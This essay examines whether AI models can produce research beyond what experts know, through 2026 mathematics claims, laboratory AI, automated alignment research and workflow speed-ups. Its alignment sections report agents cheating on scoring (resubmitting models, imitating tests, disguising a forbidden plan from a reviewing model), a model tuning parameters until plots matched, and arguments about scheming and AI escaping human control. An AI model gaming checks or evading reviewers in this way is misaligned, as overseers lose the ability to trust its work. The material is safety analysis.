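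The subset problem, which dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, is probably his oldest open question. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same total. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets in which the fraction was about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes if n is large enough. The model used linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices, from which it constructed the sets. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular arrangements of points), which he found more natural.

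The benchmark requires Lean proofs, and writing one can take far more work than finding the argument. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could therefore solve a problem but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

The low score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone. Many of these solutions came from 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that OpenAI published on 6 October.

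The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The ratio of families to problems, about 9%, isn't a success rate, because OpenAI left out solutions it thought minor and some of the published ones may be wrong. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that most results followed one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The exceptions included some of the best-known claims.

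OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of the results and acknowledged that the others might contain errors. The independent mathematicians who advised on the release haven't endorsed the results. 24 Канал's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), a Ukrainian outlet's account of a mathematician's article in The Conversation, reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn or corrected some of the papers. The mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on a problem he had long cared about and found it so unclear that, as a journal referee, he would have rejected it at once. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and its reply described the result as a serious hallucination. That reply is weak evidence, since an older model may have been unable to follow the argument.

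### Proofs that nobody has fully understood

OpenAI's most famous claim shows how a company can organise the three steps of discovery. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling the question. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents and encouraged them to try different approaches. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from other prize problems, and later passed the most useful insights from group to group. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

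People made several of the important choices here, including which problem to concentrate on. They also started after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had been working on related equations. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their drafts, some of which they had kept in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work. It initially said it couldn't rule out that data derived from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Even if that is right, the rumour was a useful hint, because people search harder when they believe an answer exists.

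Clay said in September that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its written paper. In one lemma, for example, the written bound uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean bound needs five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, but say that it doesn't verify the written argument. They take no position on whether that argument is correct.

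Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version of their argument, the model returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

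On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result than OpenAI's, a blowup with no outside force pushing the fluid. OpenAI's version needed a force, which Clay's rules allow. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explained that nobody could fully check Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof because they had not released a numerical data file that one step depends on.

On the same day, Alpöge announced a bigger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how far the prime numbers deviate from their expected spacing. Claude had attempted it earlier in the year and produced a lesser result, which Anthropic described as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. This time Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied important steps, some of which he said he had not yet mastered. He released 17 million lines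 of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, so people still have to confirm that the statement is the right one. Within a day, the organisation that develops Lean and the group that supports its mathematical library had done this, run the code through several independent checkers, and certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that by early December Clay had not decided whether to award the prize and that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understood the proof.

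Whether this matters depends on what people wanted from the proof. Hardly anyone doubted the hypothesis, and Maynard told The New York Times that mathematicians "really wanted to know why it was true". Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge for publishing and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, reports both remarks. A certified proof is already useful to people who need the result, because many theorems assume it, but it's much less useful to someone hoping for a method to use on the next problem.

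A similar gap appeared with Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. OpenAI said in October that a model had proved that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, which is half of another Clay problem. On 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted the proof after checking that the Lean version matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI hadn't released. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is far off.

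### Hypotheses that need a laboratory

Laboratory scientists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, so they have to test an AI's ideas by experiment. Google DeepMind and Molecule.one, a Polish company with a robotic laboratory, recently spent 31 days on a new way to make organic compounds. The researchers let the AI choose a promising direction, and it proposed a way to form bonds between carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. The new method takes place in a single vessel, while the usual approach takes several operations. The AI planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and the robots carried them out.

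Most of the reactions did not work properly at first. Chemists noticed that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped to adjust the conditions. The team eventually made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. This suggests the method can produce unfamiliar molecules, though it doesn't prove that nobody had made them before. According to Inc. Russia, the method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative, but nobody has yet tested the method at industrial scale.

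The robots made this project somewhat like mathematics, because the AI could propose hundreds of reactions and find out fairly soon which ones worked. Cancer research rarely allows that. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates scientific hypotheses, how to attack MYC, a protein that goes out of control in most cancers. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one. Her laboratory had wanted to dissolve the clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene, but the remaining strategy was to stick them together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. A colleague said they had never thought of anything like it.

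Before the search began, however, Pertl and her colleague spent nearly an hour correcting the system. It had mistaken the protein clusters, which were the target, for the drug, and it had assumed that they always switch genes on, when some switch them off. Infobae, retelling a feature in Nature, comments that without this hour the 108 strategies would have addressed a problem that didn't exist. A beginner couldn't have made those corrections. When Pertl repeated the request some weeks later, limiting it to the time and money of a doctorate, Co-Scientist found no viable hypothesis. Infobae reports no experiment on the original idea.

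Co-Scientist evidently proposed ideas well and did some of the choosing, but it left out cost until Pertl added it. The single candidate on its shortlist may be a brilliant guess or a bad one, and only slow experiments can settle that. OpenAI met the same limit on a larger scale when it used thousands of agents to study how disrupting genes affects cells across the mouse brain. Its researchers estimated that people would need months to a year for the same analysis, and the agents' ratings of novelty and value agreed with those of human experts. OpenAI still described the output as leads for further experiments.

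### Replacing a framework

An Asimov Press essay questions whether systems like these will change how scientists think. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing prediction errors on data that people have already sorted into categories, so they adopt those categories. William Farr, a physician in Victorian London, believed that bad air caused cholera and found that deaths were higher in low-lying districts. The pattern was real, but the explanation was that those districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. A model trained on his records might have predicted deaths very well, but it wouldn't have found the cause, because he had organised his data around air. The essay uses the term "hypernormal science" for the danger that prediction keeps improving while people lose the ability to ask new kinds of question.

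The blog Noahpinion takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that much scientific innovation has consisted of carrying an insight from one field to another, and that a model that has read the literature of every field can do this better than any person. It expects AI to remove most of the delay between getting an experimental result and explaining it. But it concedes that AI seems to be progressing more slowly on open-ended conceptual work, and that people may have to keep doing some of that work for a long time.

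The essay's argument applies better to a model that learns only from Farr's tables than to current language models, which developers train on text from many fields and on tasks that involve repeated trial and error. One of the essay's own examples also supports the opposing view. It credits Darwin with borrowing from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics. If he arrived at natural selection partly by combining ideas from other fields, a system that is good at combining ideas might sometimes produce a new framework.

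A better reason for doubt is that frameworks are very hard to check. When Einstein published special relativity, Hendrik Lorentz already had a theory that explained the known experiments about equally well. Einstein's proved better over the following years because people could do more with it. No test available at the time would have picked it out from a thousand alternatives, so generating that many wouldn't have helped much.

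A model's choice of question is hard to check for the same reason. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right lemmas, the intermediate statements a proof relies on, is often much harder than proving them.

The Riemann proof is not yet good evidence on this question because nobody understands it. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Nobody can yet say whether Claude produced either. Alpöge expects that most of the argument will turn out to be unnecessary. Mathematicians are also still working through a 900-page draft proof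 that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, the problem may have been closer to human reach than people thought.

### How late the frontier comes

Models have already produced mathematical results that no expert had. They did so within about a year of the Boston trial, in which beginners with models did no better overall than beginners without them, but the comparison is loose because the trial used older models. GPT-6 Astra allows a closer comparison, since it refuted Erdős's 1931 conjecture yet met fewer than half of the criteria in the LabBench study for decisions that laboratories had already made. This is hard to reconcile with a single scale of ability. Premise 3 may still be true within a single field, since a model that proves new theorems can certainly handle textbook mathematics. But the argument compares research in any field with misuse in a few, so the premise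 also has to hold across fields.

A model could go past the frontier without being cleverer than the best experts. If Witten is right about Balaban, the Yang–Mills proof needed more people to do difficult work along a path that somebody had already marked out. A company can supply the equivalent of those people by running thousands of copies of a model. Together, the copies could reach a result that no specialist has, even if each is no better than a good specialist. Where results are easy to check, the gap between matching experts and surpassing them may be small.

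The premise has more support in biology. The immunologist may need a clinical trial lasting years to learn whether one candidate works. She can't test a thousand guesses, so she needs a model with good enough judgement to put the right one on a short list. Robotic laboratories like Molecule.one's could speed up some kinds of experiment, but not clinical trials.

The premise is most plausible for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, whose results are hard to check by experiment or formal proof. Ten thousand agents working on such a question would produce many answers, and people would have no quick way to tell which were right.

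## What alignment research asks of a model

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and only some of it is conceptual. A researcher might spend a month stopping a chatbot from agreeing with its users' mistakes, or years working out how people could safely rely on a system that understands its work better than they do. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts the problem as solved only if people can get a significant share of the benefits of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person) from the systems themselves. A model that can help fix the chatbot may not be able to help solve this larger problem.

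### Scores, experiments and arguments

In an essay on whether AI could do alignment research safely, Carlsmith divides research by how people find out whether it is any good.

The easiest results to check are improvements in a measurable score, which he calls "number go up" work. Suppose a chatbot accepts a user's false claim in 40% of test conversations, and a researcher finds a training method that cuts this to 10%. Anyone can rerun the test, then run a different one to check that the chatbot hasn't just learned to pass the first. Much ordinary AI development works this way, which is one reason some people think it is unusually easy to automate.

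Other alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science. For example, researchers who want to know how well a model will do on problems too hard for them to grade can train it on easy physics problems, test it on moderately hard ones, and treat the result as evidence about the hardest. The score alone doesn't settle the question. Colleagues will ask whether the experiment was good and whether another explanation fits, then run more experiments to decide between the explanations. Carlsmith thinks people judge this kind of work fairly well, in physics and biology as in AI, because experiments and mathematical proofs keep correcting them. Economists have a harder time because they often can't run controlled experiments.

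Conceptual research gets little help from either. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do by having two of them debate while a person judges. Nobody could test the idea properly at the time, so other researchers could only assess it by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophers work in much the same way, and many of their disagreements have lasted centuries. Researchers became able to test parts of the proposal as models improved, so a question can stop being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense just because the technology has improved.

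One reader of the essay objected that ordinary science requires conceptual judgement throughout. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. A researcher who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two answers, and conclude that biology is messy. According to the reader, the figures differed because one rested on a mistaken, unstated assumption. Finding that kind of error requires asking whether a measurement measures what researchers think it does, and an AI that learned only from experimental results might never ask.

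Carlsmith agreed that it takes conceptual thinking to suspect the assumption. But he classifies ideas by how people can check them, not by the kind of thinking that produced them. A biologist could probably test this explanation once somebody suggested it, so he would still call it ordinary science. He also agreed that companies that want AI to do biology will have to make it good at conceptual thinking. The reader replied that people can check a flaw that a model points out, but if the model reports no flaws, they can't tell whether it has missed one. Carlsmith thought other sciences would face the same difficulty. He is probably right, but that means even the empirical part of alignment research needs a model with some judgement that nobody can easily test.

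### A system just good enough

In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that researchers build an AI system capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research, then use it to help align more capable systems. This is a smaller goal than fully solving alignment. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many things at once. Carlsmith, following Leike, calls such a system an "alignment MVP", short for minimum viable product.

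The plan depends on people recognising good research that they couldn't have produced themselves. Leike told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In his original proposal he wondered what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. Such a wide search works well when a computer can check every idea, but people judging by argument alone could easily choose a wrong idea because it was the most convincing.

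Leike's answer was that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with an AI's help, they can't recognise one from a human researcher either, and the field is stuck anyway. Carlsmith thinks this leaves something out, because people usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to get the answer right, and much less evidence that a model is.

He still favours the plan. He argues that if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the lesser system, and that they might manage the lesser system even if they couldn't build the superintelligence. He expects empirical alignment research to be about as hard to automate as physics or biology, and he is cautiously optimistic that reaching an alignment MVP won't take major new ideas that nobody can test. He assumes that getting from there to safe superintelligence will take such ideas. He hopes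 that by then automated researchers will have run many experiments on how to check AI's work, so that people will know better when to trust it on conceptual questions.

Barnett and Gillen (2024) are far more pessimistic. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they argue that an AI able to do hard new science would be dangerous because of what such science demands. Nobody can write out the steps for curing cancer, so people can only tell the AI what outcome they want. The AI will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw, so it can't have learned a response to each one in advance. It therefore has to work out new routes to the outcome as it goes, which means it will behave much like something pursuing a goal.

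The danger comes from how developers give a model that goal. They reward good behaviour, but many different goals would lead to the same behaviour during training, so the model is unlikely to end up with exactly the one they intended. A system that is good at getting round obstacles could then also get round human control. On this account, any system capable enough to do the research would be dangerous, even if its only users were experts who were careful not to misuse it.

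Barnett and Gillen put alignment research in this class. They have in mind an AI that speeds the work up thirtyfold by doing about 97% of it. The work has to produce a more powerful system that people can be confident in, and Barnett and Gillen expect that to take new mathematics, large experiments and a lot of engineering. They state this belief without arguing for it at length. They accept that an AI can be both safe and useful for simpler tasks, such as writing fairly simple code, but doubt that such an AI could speed up research dramatically.

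The mathematical results of 2026 only partly support Barnett and Gillen. GPT-6 Astra must have overcome obstacles that nobody had foreseen to refute Erdős's 1931 conjecture, so models can now do some of what they describe. But people could state its target exactly, and it only had to produce a proof. A project lasting years, with changing aims and many kinds of work, might need the more general and more dangerous ability that Barnett and Gillen describe.

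### Automated researchers on ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much alignment research current models can do when people can score the results. Their study, from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, covers ten ways in which models misbehave:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
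|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
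| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Meets the measure of success without doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The researchers were AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, sent the result to a separate program for scoring, and shared the score with the others. The agents could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

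Each failure had three to five tests. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it one third. The agents therefore had to find methods that worked on every test. The scoring program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

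The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, the study collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

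Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed or revising it. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and learned from every score. The best of 150 noisy scores is probably partly luck, so the agents' winning margin is somewhat too large. The study may not have attracted the strongest alignment researchers, who would have better ideas if they had more time and more reason to care. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could choose the failures and build the tests, agents could find many promising methods, and people could then refine them. A fairer contest would give human researchers the same two days and feedback as the agents.

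The agents also did no better when they started from one of the human ideas. They may no longer need an expert to point them in the right direction, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but they already had plenty of human guidance from published research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on better answers of its own, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used a standard technique called preference optimisation. In a single trial run without the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap, down from 29%.

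A model rated the novelty of the agents' winning methods for these two failures at 39 and 42, close to its ratings of 36 and 41 for the human ideas. When the researchers let agents use only methods the model rated as novel enough, the ratings rose to 64 and 66. In a separate audit that simulates situations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, so greater novelty didn't reliably improve the alignment research.

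All this tests only how well agents raise a score. People had already identified the failures and built ways to measure them, and no such test exists for a failure that nobody has noticed. The agents sometimes pursued the score at the expense of the aim. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating. In most of these cases, agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. Still, the pattern resembles the one Barnett and Gillen describe, and Chen and colleagues warn that agents that tried harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

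### Deciding whether a system is safe

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's audit score to 65% with a method that used only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. But somebody still has to decide what these scores imply about the model's behaviour once millions of people are using it, because no test can determine that.

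*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that the main obstacle to automating alignment research is tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding how much a test result shows about a model's behaviour in real use, and combining many such results into an estimate of whether the next model is safe.

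The second task is difficult because pieces of evidence can share a hidden weakness. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest that a new model isn't scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. Suppose that scheming and not scheming seemed equally likely beforehand, and that each paper's test would pass every model that isn't scheming but also one in three that are. If the tests' errors are independent, the odds against scheming are now 3¹⁰ to 1, about 59,000 to 1. But suppose there is a one in ten chance that all ten papers rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, and that the mistake would make any scheming model pass. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 1 in 11. This difference comes entirely from a judgement about the theory the papers share, even though each paper may be competent.

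Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI's work to be harder to catch. Training a model to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Models also make mistakes that no person would, and many copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. In most sciences, somebody eventually notices an error because later experiments fail. But an error in a safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

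These are reasons for caution more than evidence that automation will fail, and the authors acknowledge that many of the mistakes models make today are fairly easy to catch. Carlsmith agrees that making the case that a system is safe is partly conceptual work. He thinks people could do most of that work themselves for an alignment MVP, whereas Bowkis and colleagues worry about what happens as people hand over more of it.

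### Speeding up only the useful abilities

If models lack this kind of judgement, developers could try to improve it ahead of models' other abilities. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider what it would take for people to hand over nearly all safety work to AI. The AI would need to be good at messy conceptual problems, at foreseeing safety problems, and at making strategic decisions and forming sound beliefs with little feedback. They want this handover to become possible earlier relative to more dangerous milestones.

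Their reasons concern which abilities arrive first. An AI might be able to seize control before it has all the abilities that safety research needs. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to seize control could also do alignment research as well as top human experts, but when a reader of his essay doubted this, he allowed that it might be false for some range of ability. Less capable systems are also less likely to scheme and easier to supervise, so it would be safer to hand the work to the weakest system that could do it. An earlier handover would also give the AI more time to prepare for whatever came next.

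The proposal has weaknesses, some of which it acknowledges. It favors improving narrower skills, such as philosophical reasoning, because improving a model's general usefulness would speed up AI development. It also warns that any AI good enough to take over the research might already be extremely powerful. Conceptual problems come with little data, so an AI may need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as a human expert. An AI that could do this might quickly become superhuman by learning from far more data than any person sees. The proposal guesses, though not confidently, that such efficient learning won't be necessary.

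A critic of plans like this argues that the skills aren't separate. Models are unreliable on problems that have no known right answer, and this holds back AI development as well as alignment research. Asking models to "think step by step" seemed only to make their answers more careful, but in the critic's account it led to reasoning models, a breakthrough for AI in general. Faster progress would also leave less time for anything people can't speed up, such as negotiating a pause in AI development. And a model that reasoned well about alignment might still flatter the people it worked for, so the critic thinks making models trustworthy is more urgent.

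The critic would reconsider if somebody showed that a narrow ability could improve without any general method behind it, but nobody seems to have done so for the abilities in question. Redwood Research expects commercial pressure to solve many of the difficulties, which also supports the critic, because companies will pay for better judgement only if they need it too. Carlsmith finds this overlap reassuring because companies will work on the same obstacles that hold back alignment research. But if everyone needs the same abilities, safety researchers probably can't get them much sooner than anyone else.

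The two fields may still advance at different speeds. If a method for making models more capable doesn't work, people will eventually see it in test scores or sales, while a failed alignment method may go unnoticed. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay concluded that AI development may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

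### How much of it lies past the frontier

The ten-failure study suggests that a model can produce useful new alignment results by varying published methods and testing them, without having better ideas than human researchers. Premise 2, that useful research needs results beyond what any expert knows, is technically true of such work because any research result is new, but it makes the work sound harder than it is. Where people already have good tests, a model can produce useful results if it knows the literature and can run experiments.

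Ordinary empirical work requires more of a model, which has to choose which experiment to run and notice when a result is misleading. Good researchers already do both, so a model would only have to match them, but the LabBench results suggest that models still fall short on comparable decisions in biology. There seems to be no equally direct test for alignment research.

Premise 2 fits conceptual work best. A model can't simply learn what the experts know, because the experts disagree about which existing work is any good. Greenblatt and Stastny think that AI with the judgement of a thoughtful human safety researcher would probably be enough, and that experiments could settle many of the disagreements. If they are right, even conceptual work may not need a model wiser than everyone now doing it.

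Nobody has measured how much of the field each kind of work takes up. One participant in the discussion of the Redwood proposal guessed that AI which could do week-long machine-learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas, could speed up safety work by five to ten times if it was fast and cheap enough. By Barnett and Gillen's arithmetic, such an AI would be doing 80 to 90% of the work. Their thirtyfold speed-up requires 97%, so the two estimates differ by less than a fifth of the labour. That share probably includes most of the conceptual questions, such as which failures to look for and whether a very capable system is safe to release. Most alignment research therefore seems to need much less from a model than the argument assumes, but the part that may need more could determine whether the rest is useful.

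## Research work that needs no discovery

An immunologist looking for a vaccine spends only part of her time coming up with ideas. She also reads other groups' papers, writes code to process measurements, repeats published experiments and runs standard statistics, all of which thousands of people know how to do. If a model does this work for her, the project can still produce a result that is new to the field, because she supplies the new ideas herself.

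According to premise 2, useful research needs results beyond the research frontier. Even when a project does need such results, a model can help with the routine work by drawing only on existing expert practice, which is also what it needs to help an attacker under premise 1. It may need less to help the immunologist, who can catch mistakes that a beginner would miss.

### What a project consists of

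Her project might include these tasks:

| Task | Example | Is existing expert practice enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Finding every published trial of a similar vaccine | Yes |
| Coding | Writing software to process blood-test readings | Yes |
| Replication | Repeating another group's experiment | Yes |
| Standard analysis | Comparing antibody levels in two groups of animals | Yes, once somebody has chosen the comparison |
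| Choosing the question | Deciding which part of the pathogen to target | Rarely |
| Interpreting results | Working out why a candidate that protected mice failed in people | Sometimes |

The line between routine work and discovery isn't sharp. Repeating an experiment is routine, but if the result differs from the original, someone has to work out which group made the mistake.

Models can already do a good deal of the routine work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on a benchmark for reproducing published results, and that fifteen months later they were scoring about as high as the test allows. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving Claude a contract laboratory's raw files and a two-sentence request. Claude finished two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity of a sample at 96.4%, where the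 laboratory had found 96.33%. Anthropic also reports that Biomni, an AI agent for biology, completed a genome-wide association study in 20 minutes. Such studies look for links between genetic variants and traits, and can take months. Anthropic chose these last two examples to advertise its models, so they are poor evidence of how often such work goes well.

The value of this help depends on how much of a project is routine, and good figures on how researchers divide their time are hard to find. The closest substitute is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the output of the company's coding agents into six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were producing more of everything, especially technical help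 and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. These shares measure the agents' words rather than researchers' time, and a decision that takes a week may need only one sentence to report.

### How much faster the project goes

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, 80 of them routine, and a model makes the routine part ten times faster. The 80 days become 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the model did the routine part instantly, the other 20 days of work would remain, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

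In general, if f is the routine share of the work and k is how many times faster the model makes it, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/k],

which can never exceed 1/(1 − f). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Routine share of the project | Routine part 10 times faster | Routine part 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
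| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

A much faster model is almost no more help on a project that is half routine. If 80% of a project is routine, a model that could also take over most of the remaining judgement, and so do 95% of the work, would help more than one that did the same 80% ten times faster again.

The formula assumes that nobody has to check the model's work. If checking takes a quarter as long as the work used to, the 80 routine days become 8 days for the model and 20 for the checker. The project then takes 48 days, only 2.1 times as fast as before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote so much of Anthropic's code that human review became the slowest step, and the company cited Amdahl's law.

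The formula also assumes the researcher is idle while the model works. If she could hand over the routine part completely, each project would take only 20 days of her time, and she could finish five in 100 days of her own work even if the model worked no faster than she had. She could then publish more without finishing any single project sooner. OpenAI says more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once, but a researcher can't hand the work over completely if the agents keep needing her help.

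### A physicist and a fast assistant

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, has written openly about working this way. NDTV Profit reports that Claude reproduced the results of one of his papers in about 20 minutes. The coding had originally taken him weeks. The work was routine because he already had the answers and could check Claude's results against them immediately. If the coding took him three 40-hour weeks, Claude was 360 times as fast. At that speed, the time saved on a whole project depends almost entirely on how much of it was coding.

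In March 2026, Schwartz described writing a new paper with Claude in two weeks instead of the usual year, going through more than 110 drafts. Part of this 26-fold speed-up is probably because people who take a year to write a paper also have other things to do. If all of it came from Claude's help, the part only Schwartz could do would have been less than 4% of the work.

He also found the model sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge whether it was right. At one stage it adjusted parameters until the plots matched, without finding the errors that made them disagree. A student might have missed this and published the paper. Anthropic found something similar among programmers when it analysed about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It concluded that success depended on how well the user understood the problem.

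Over the summer, Schwartz looked for problems that suited Claude. He built a toolkit called BootLoops for exact calculations, and Claude used it to work out 30 difficult integrals from particle physics, 15 of which nobody had calculated before. The same kinds of equation turn up in many subjects, so he then used the toolkit in other fields. NDTV Profit reports that after three months he had 36 manuscripts across 18 fields. They include a model of how forest trees live and die, and a study of 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations.

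The answers to those 15 integrals were new in the narrow sense that nobody had them before, but finding them seems to have required applying a method carefully more than having a new idea.

Schwartz acknowledges that the results were often correct but scientifically dull, and that the model couldn't tell which questions were interesting. An ecologist warned him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz says he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with it in others, which leaves him a little like the novice there. He relied on specialists to steer the work, and their time is presumably now the scarce resource. His count of manuscripts doesn't show how many will survive review, and the company that makes the model published his account of the summer's work on its website.

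### What agents do when nobody steers

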